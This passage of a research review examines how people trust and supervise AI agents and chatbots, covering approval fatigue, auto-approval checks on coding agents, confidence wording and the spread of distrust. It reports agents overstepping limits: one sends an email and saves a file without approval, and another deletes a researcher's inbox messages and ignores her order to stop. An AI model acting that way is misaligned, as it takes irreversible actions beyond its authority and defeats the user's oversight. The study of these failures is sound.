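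When the researchers asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One student had told the agent to send the email but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person reviewed them. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved the schedule as a file.

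Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction *delegation regret*. The user accepts that the agent did the work well but regrets that it acted without authorization. The email is an imperfect example. Students rated it the least successful of the five tasks, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. They had also authorized the agent to send the email, since the task called for it, but they had not approved the text that went out under their name.

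### Reversibility, visibility and stakes

The researchers suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone do not have this effect. Their main evidence is that the submission check, unlike the email, scored much like the low-stakes tasks despite its higher stakes.

The study cannot show that stakes matter less than reversibility or visibility, because no task had the agent take a high-stakes action. Submitting an assignment may be irreversible, but the agent only picked out the final version and looked for missing materials, and the student could check both before handing in the work. The study therefore compared an agent that acted with one that gave advice.

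The study also cannot separate the effects of reversibility and visibility, since no task involved a permanent action that nobody else would see, or a visible one that the student could undo. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email task differed from the submission check in several ways. All 20 students did the tasks in the same order, with invented documents and a test email account. They were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing them first, and another agent might not have caused such regret.

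A larger experiment allows a rough test of these explanations. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. Two of the three groups, with 78 people in total, had to allow or deny all seven:

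| Action beyond the request | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 86% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 44% |
| Read private messages | 40% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 38% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 36% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 36% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 26% |

Most people approved the phone call, even though it can't be taken back and someone else hears it. They approved the permanent deletion about as often as reading bank transactions, which changes nothing in the account. They approved the public post least often, perhaps because strangers could learn from it that the user's home may be empty. People seem to have considered how much harm each action could do, which would mean that stakes matter after all. This evidence is also weak, because there were only one or two actions of each kind.

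Approving an action is also different from wanting to be asked about it. The third group in the experiment, 35 people, set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Of these, 31 chose "ask" for sending or publishing, 31 for spending money and 29 for deleting. People can therefore want a say in an action even when it isn't visible to others.

Programmers are also wary of letting agents delete files. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 67% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read files without changing them.

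Despite the students' reaction to the email, many people would want an AI to handle at least some of their communication. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), communication averaged 2.37, just below travel at 2.40 and well above mental health and emotional support at 1.51. In a quarter of the communication scenarios, people wanted the AI to do everything.

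People may want an agent to do the work but leave the final decision to them. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". However, only 9% of the written answers explicitly included review, choice or a final decision by the user. The other respondents may have taken such control for granted, or not thought about it because no agent had yet sent anything without asking them.

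### Asking for approval and giving it

People who ask to approve an agent's actions do not necessarily examine them. In Yan's experiment, participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond their request. Participants who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them. As a result, the agent carried out about 60% of all unrequested actions in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the other group. Both groups reported having a lot of control.

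The 67% probably overstates the effect of writing rules. People who chose "never" for a kind of action did not see requests for it, so the figure leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. Some approvals may also have been sincere, since a user can welcome a phone call they did not think to request. The actions were simulated, and participants faced no consequences for mistakes.

Professional programmers also approve actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which write and run software. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review only the code can miss the effects of an action, because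 deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the code.

Among these developers, those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of the others), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action. Yet in an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers that Wu and colleagues cite, respondents said they would accept less AI autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome.

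The same survey complicates the idea that people set their trust task by task. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and average differences between activities for only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained and may include differences in which activities each developer gave agents more autonomy in.

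These results conflict with the student study less than they seem to. All 11 activities were parts of software development, whereas the students' tasks ranged from finding a date to writing to a professor. Many coding agents also apply permissions to a whole session or project, so granting different amounts of autonomy for testing and planning is inconvenient.

### Experience with a coding agent

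Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

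Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as steady growth in trust. In its view, experienced users still supervise the agent, but they watch and step in when necessary instead of approving each step. However, the company is studying its own product, and its data cover users' behavior but not their opinions of the agent.

The default settings explain part of the rise in automatic approval, as Anthropic acknowledges. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), users in March had to approve every file change and command by default. Some people who wanted automatic approval from the beginning may have taken a while to change the setting. On 14 August 2026, the company made "auto mode", in which a separate AI check approves or blocks each action, the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Any later increase in automatic approval will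 be even weaker evidence of trust, because users no longer have to choose it.

Users who became experienced may also have differed from other users from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent or found it useless would mostly have stopped long before that. The average could therefore rise with experience even if no individual changed their habits.

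The agent also improved over the same months. Its success rate on the hardest tasks from Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. More automatic approval could therefore be a reasonable response to a better system. Anthropic notes that the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumping when new models came out. This suggests that better models were not the only cause, although the growth may also have been gradual because people need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

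A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It has no figures on approval or interruption and measures skill at the task instead of experience with the tool. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. An expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice's. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so their greater reliance may have been justified. An AI rated both expertise and success by reading the transcripts.

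The rise in interruptions from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users does not prove that people watch more closely as they gain experience, because experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. If each prompt set off five actions for new users and 12 for experienced users, as for novices and experts, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users once per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt more often per turn but less often per action. Experience with the tool may not lengthen turns this much, however.

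### Trust or fatigue

People may also stop reading approval requests because there are so many. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful with requests over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 57% said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, so people may approve requests out of trust, fatigue or both.

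Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone does not show this, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but the two rates are not directly comparable because a plan can need changes without being dangerous.

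The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one permission request whose text the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

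The drop is consistent with fatigue, though testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving requests from their usual work. They may also have cared less than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

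These results support a change that Anthropic wanted to make to a product it sells. Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out. But he wants more independent confirmation that auto mode stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads. Outsiders can study coding agents with other data, such as *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that open-source developers chose to share. It contained over 229,000 user prompts by September 2026.

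In an independent study of code review, *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar rise in approval. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

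Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most. But good code gives a reviewer less to comment on, so better agents would produce the same pattern. The researchers did not measure whether the code improved. To separate habit from justified trust, a study would have to follow the same reviewers and include faulty code at different points, as the experiment with dangerous commands did for approval requests.

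No comparable test shows how many harmful actions people catch by interrupting an agent. In Anthropic's February data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues also stepped in more often because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

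Interrupting an agent works fairly well in programming, where people can test its changes and often undo them. It is less useful once the agent has sent an email or permanently deleted something. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

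## How a chatbot words and supports its answers

A programmer can test an agent's code, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only the text of the answer to judge it by. The developer can choose whether the chatbot gives the same answer in one line or five paragraphs, whether it begins with "I'm sure" or "I'm not sure", and whether it includes links. These choices can change how much people trust the answer without making it any better or worse, just as an "AI" label lowered people's ratings of identical medical advice.

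### A model's confidence and its users' estimates

A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can look up how strongly it favoured "C" over "A", "B" and "D" in a multiple-choice question. Users normally never see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this internal confidence with users' confidence in the answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions. Each of the 301 American participants read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each was right.

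The researchers used two measures. *Calibration error* measures how far the estimates are from the model's accuracy. To calculate it, they grouped answers with similar estimates, found the difference between the average estimate and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. *AUC* (area under the curve) measures how well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the users' calibration error and the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUCs.

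A user can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In an invented example, three people each rate the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| Estimates | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 20 points | 0.5 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 points | 0.5 |
| 90% for right answers, 70% for wrong ones | 34 points | 1 |

The second person knows exactly how accurate the model is but cannot tell which answers to reject. The third has the largest calibration error but could avoid every mistake by rejecting any answer rated below 80%.

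Steyvers and colleagues found both gaps with all three models. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 or 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by overestimating the models. Participants' calibration error was about 29 percentage points in the experiments with GPT-3.5, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

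The choice of questions may account for some of the overestimation. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had little confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected a higher score. But the choice of questions does not explain why participants could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

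### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

Participants gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they did not get better at spotting wrong answers (AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Length may therefore be one reason GPT-5 persuaded more participants than the human adviser did in the study by Jones and colleagues.

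The expressions of doubt also had a strong effect. Participants gave the lowest estimates to answers that began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am sure" appeared only when the model's confidence was high. Both gaps narrowed for all three models.

However, no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence. The wording in the experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers afterwards kept only the responses where the two happened to match. The result probably understates what matched wording could do over time, because people who repeatedly saw "I am sure" turn out to be right might learn to rely on it. On the other hand, the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels of confidence to suit their data, although they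 report that the exact values made little difference.

Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and knowing that one option is doubtful does not help someone choose among the others. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

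Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more confident than they are. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer, which would tend to be text that supports it.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots can give their confidence as a number, as weather forecasts do, but they more often use words. Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

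Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of doubt with 404 American crowd workers, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose them so that half were wrong. One group saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, half the answers began with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The fourth group had no AI. Participants in all four groups could search the internet.

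| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| Answered correctly | 74% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 65% | 33% | 48% | 40% |
| Reported searching the internet | 93% | 19% | 27% | 23% |

Participants agreed with the AI significantly less often, and were significantly more accurate, when it expressed doubt in the first person. Doubt worded impersonally changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. The gain in accuracy came from the questions the AI got wrong. Participants who saw no expression of doubt accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw first-person doubt accepted 52%. The two groups accepted almost the same share of right answers.

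This result is surprising because the researchers had added the doubt at random, so it did not indicate which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that it made people check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that did not. A search can reveal that an answer is wrong even when the warning was added at random. The multiple-choice participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had only the model's explanation and their own knowledge, which may be why better warnings did not improve their answers.

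First-person doubt may also have made people warier of the AI as a whole. Even when a wrong answer expressed no doubt, the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for participants who never saw any doubt. The impersonal group showed no such effect. The first-person group was also less inclined to use the system in future, scoring 2.91 out of 5 against 3.25, although it rated the system's trustworthiness about the same. A company might hesitate to adopt wording that improves its users' answers but makes them less keen to return.

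People's own reports don't reliably show how often they check a chatbot's sources. In roughly two-thirds of cases, participants said they had based their answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link in only about a third. Some may have read only the links' titles, as one participant described doing.

The group without AI did slightly better than any group with it, but only because the AI was wrong so often. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate AI, people would do better with the plain version than with no AI once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

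### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most chatbots support their answers with an explanation, links to sources or both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested these separately. They gave 308 American adults questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional chatbot, half of them wrong, with every combination of explanation and sources.

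| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Own answers correct, overall | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Opened a source | – | – | 28% | 24% |

The overall accuracy figures follow from the first two rows. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the right answers were unexpected and the wrong ones sounded more plausible.

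Explanations led participants to accept more answers, both right and wrong. They also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the chatbot gave a right answer without sources, 71% said they were likely to ask one if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was. Sources were more useful because they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

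Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. When the chatbot was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources and didn't click. People who click may also be more careful in other ways, so the difference does not show exactly how much reading the sources helped.

The sources in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate, and the researchers warn that poor sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Even relevant sources can mislead. The physicians who used CORA, the skin-disease assistant, often abandoned a correct answer when they thought one of its sources supported a wrong answer.

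Some of the chatbot's explanations contradicted its answers. For the question about Brazil, it answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned contradictions to questions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.

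### More trust or better judgment

Explanations mainly raised trust, whereas sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. To see the difference, suppose a user accepts half of an AI's right answers to yes-or-no questions and half of its wrong ones. A more confident tone raises both shares to 80%. Alternatively, a useful warning raises acceptance of right answers to 55% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 30%. Rejecting a wrong answer gives the user the right one, so the number of correct decisions in 100 would be:

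| | AI right 80 times in 100 | AI right 40 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 50 | 50 |
| With the confident tone | 68 | 44 |
| With the useful warning | 58 | 64 |

With the better AI, the confident tone leads the user to accept 64 of its 80 right answers and reject 4 of its 20 wrong ones, for 68 correct decisions. The useful warning leads the user to accept 44 right answers and reject 14 wrong ones, for 58 correct decisions. The tone does more good here only because the AI is much better than the user, and with the weaker AI it does harm. The tone doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, since 20% of the answers the user accepts are wrong with or without it, compared with 12% with the warning.

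The same arithmetic applies to the experiment with explanations and sources. At the chatbot's actual accuracy of 50%, participants did best with sources alone. If it had been right 90% of the time and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have been correct 72% of the time with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both, all well below the 90% they would have got by accepting every answer. Explanations alone and sources alone would be equally good at an accuracy of about 75%. A developer could therefore find that explanations improve users' results even though they make mistakes no easier to spot. Adding explanations for that reason is risky, because the benefit disappears on topics where the chatbot is less accurate.

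### Letting users correct the system

The chance to correct a system's mistakes may also affect trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested this on two tasks, neither of which used a chatbot. In one, 107 people reviewed 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw new ones. In the other task, people checked whether the system had correctly identified passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some also changed its list of the five words that best showed the topic.

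The systems were right 80% of the time in every round and never learned from anyone's corrections. Participants in the photograph task nonetheless thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first, and those who redrew boxes were more likely to say it had got worse. In the textbook task, participants thought the system had improved, and those who changed the word lists rated it much like everyone else. A repeat with 94 students, who saw the passages in varying order, gave the same result.

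Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how objective the corrections were. A face is either in the box or not, so drawing a new box calls attention to an obvious failure. There is no single correct list of five words, so changing the list may feel more like adjusting the system to one's own way of thinking. If they are right, letting users correct a chatbot could make it seem worse at arithmetic but not at writing speeches.

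The evidence for this is suggestive at best. According to the abstract, correcting objective errors lowered trust, but the photograph experiment found no significant effect on trust ratings or estimated accuracy. An earlier study by the same researchers found both effects. The tasks also differed in other ways. The textbook system showed the words behind its decisions, whereas the boxes explained very little. And people who gave the textbook system no feedback were just as likely to believe it had improved, so the chance to correct it cannot have caused that belief. A better test would use one task and vary only whether the corrections have a right answer.

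### The same tone from different models

How confident a chatbot should sound depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, covers factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It measures a model's "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all its responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and non-answers. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The published scores imply a rate of about 57% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting.

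The rate shows how much a user can infer from a model answering at all. A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the best overall score on the test, answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly, so about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first gives a wrong answer 4% of the time and the second 57%, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first model therefore gives about one wrong answer, and it is right about 98% of the time when it answers, so a confident tone is justified. The second gives about 17 wrong answers and is right about 80% of the time when it answers, so the same tone would hide those errors. If both models began every answer with "I'm not sure, but", users of the first would have to check about 71 answers to find one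 mistake, and many would soon ignore the warning.

The right tone can also change from one version of a model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. If each model had failed to answer 30 of 100 questions correctly, the older one would have given about 28 wrong answers and the newer one about 15. The firm removed some easy questions from the test in October, so these earlier figures are not strictly comparable with those for the Google and Anthropic models.

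Developers could train every model to decline when it is unsure, but users would lose many correct answers. In one realistic scenario in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it could give no more than about 37 right answers and two wrong ones. The loss is this large because a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, even when that confidence is accurate on average. In one set of 30 tests, the average AUC for this separation was 0.79, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found.

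A model could instead give doubtful answers with a warning, so that users who can check them still benefit. The warnings would have to match that particular model's confidence, and developers would need to retest them whenever they replaced the model.

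## Whether one machine's failure lowers trust in others

People usually trust a machine less after it makes a mistake. They may also lose trust in the machines around it, or in machines of the same kind that they have never used. Researchers first studied this spread of distrust among the parts of a simulated factory, and later among separate AI systems.

### The pasteurization plant

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated milk pasteurization plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. One subsystem sometimes failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. Participants' trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others, as Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) describe in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*.

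Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), covers four experiments with the plant. Some faults were brief and others continued, and their effects on trust developed over several trials. Operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. People tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves.

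The same loss of trust can change one operator's behaviour but not another's, depending on their self-confidence. In an invented example, two operators each rate their trust in a pump's controller at 8 out of 10, and a fault lowers both ratings to 6. The operator whose self-confidence is 5 leaves the pump on automatic, while the one whose self-confidence is 7 switches to manual.

Lee's statistical model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's general preference for automatic or manual control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Models of this type usually also use past behaviour to predict present behaviour, so some of that success may come from operators keeping the setting they already had.

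*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) used a similar simulation to study how far distrust spreads. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it didn't affect the system's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component. For example, an operator who sees a pump control the flow badly might also doubt what its display shows. But distrust did not spread to an independent component of the same plant, or to other systems.

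This pattern makes sense because two functions of one pump are more likely to share a fault than two separate machines are. Operators watched the automation more closely when they distrusted it, which gave them a chance to find out whether their distrust was justified. Those who switched to manual control had less chance to do so because they no longer saw how the automatic controller would have performed.

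Later researchers could not reproduce one part of this work. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II* and records it as failed. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that trust in a machine begins as faith and only later rests on its dependability and predictability. Jieun Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), which also repeated the plant task, found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The disagreement is about how trust develops, so it leaves open whether the finding on the spread of distrust would hold up.

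### One faulty gauge among several

In experiments with cockpit-style gauges, distrust spread from one component to others. Trust is *system-wide* when one bad component lowers trust in all of them, and *component-specific* when a person judges each component by its own record.

*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) summarises three of these experiments. In the first, by Keller and Rice, participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for system errors. Each gauge had an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and participants could follow its advice or ignore it. When one aid was unreliable, participants also trusted the reliable one less.

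When there were only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight, with only one unreliable aid among them. Distrust of the unreliable aid still spread to the others.

When people treat all the aids as one unit, the size of their errors depends on how many aids there are. Suppose someone expects every aid to perform at the group's average. If one aid is right 100% of the time and the other 70%, this person expects 85% from both, which is 15 points too low for the good aid and 15 points too high for the bad one. With seven perfect aids and one at 70%, they expect about 96% from each. That is 4 points too low for the good aids but 26 points too high for the bad one, so the greater danger is over-reliance on the faulty aid. Participants did not go this far, however. Lopez and colleagues report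 that participants lost less trust in the reliable aids than in the unreliable one.

Geels-Blair and colleagues also compared two kinds of error. An aid gives a *false alarm* when it reports a fault that isn't there, and it makes a *miss* when it fails to report a real one. False alarms lowered trust in the other aids more than misses did. This may be because a false alarm interrupts people and makes them check a gauge that turns out to be fine, while a miss can go unnoticed. If so, the spread of distrust depends on how noticeable an error is, and a missed engine fault could reduce trust in the other aids less than a false alarm would, even if it did far more damage.

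According to Lopez and colleagues, system-wide trust can also make people respond more slowly, double-check reliable aids and perform worse. Two attempts to prevent system-wide trust had limited success. In one, participants who received feedback on every component's performance no longer trusted all the components equally, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the others. In the other, participants' distrust spread across four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape just as it did across four that looked alike.

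Rice and colleagues found the same effect in imagined situations. They asked 94 Americans to picture a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. These participants also trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens less. In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light lowered their trust in parts such as the cruise control and antilock brakes.

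Participants knew nothing about the reliability of the other devices, so some loss of trust was more reasonable than in the gauge experiments, where people could see how each aid performed. For example, a rental company that overlooks a broken warning light may have overlooked the brakes too.

### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tested whether people would distinguish between the parts of a system better if each part had its own voice. 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the others had an assistant with its own name and voice for each room. Voice control worked perfectly in every room for 12 trials. Over the next 48 trials, it failed 40% of the time in the living room.

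| Trust (0–100), before and after the failures began | One voice | Four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room, where the failure occurred. With one voice, they lost trust in the living room but gained trust in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a failure in one room coincided with changes in all of them. But distrust did not spread, and the single voice did better at bringing students' trust in the other three rooms closer to the level warranted, since those rooms never failed.

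The number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the assistance. They usually used it in about a third to a half of trials. This fits Lee's account of trust and self-confidence. Students rated their confidence in doing the task by hand above 90 out of 100, far above their trust in any room's assistance, so they had little reason to use it.

Time pressure may explain why distrust spread in the gauge experiments but not in the plant or the smart home. Lopez and colleagues point out that people who are short of time or busy with a second task may not be able to keep track of each part. Experience may matter too. Lee and Moray's participants worked with the plant over several days, while most later studies used novices for about an hour. None of these experiments varied time pressure or experience while keeping the system the same.

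### From one government algorithm to another

Unlike the parts of a cockpit or a house, different governments' algorithms don't belong to one system. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether a failure by one government's algorithm makes people expect failures from another government's. Its 13 studies had 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, people read a news story about an algorithm, or an official, that had wrongly calculated benefits in one US state. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm, or an official, in another state was to get them wrong too.

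| Story | Another algorithm would err | Another official would err |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security benefits | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the algorithms (or officials) have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

People expected a second failure more strongly from algorithms than from officials. This held in a representative American sample (second row) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (third row). In another of the studies, the effect did not depend on people's scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms.

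Longoni and colleagues explain the result by how alike the members of each group seem. People rated algorithms doing this work as more alike (5.60 out of 7) than officials doing it (4.46). The last two rows of the table provide the best test of this explanation because they come from a single experiment. When the story added that different contractors train the algorithms and that the algorithms have little in common, the gap between algorithms and officials shrank from 0.89 to 0.19 and was no longer significant.

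These experiments had no group that read about a government where nothing had gone wrong, so some of the gap could come from people's existing low opinion of algorithms. The last row suggests that this accounts for only a small part of the gap, since a general dislike of algorithms should have remained despite the added note.

The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted an official who made the final decision (4.30, compared with 4.60 for an official alone). This is weaker evidence about whether distrust spreads, because people may still have thought the second algorithm was as bad as the first but expected the official to catch its mistakes.

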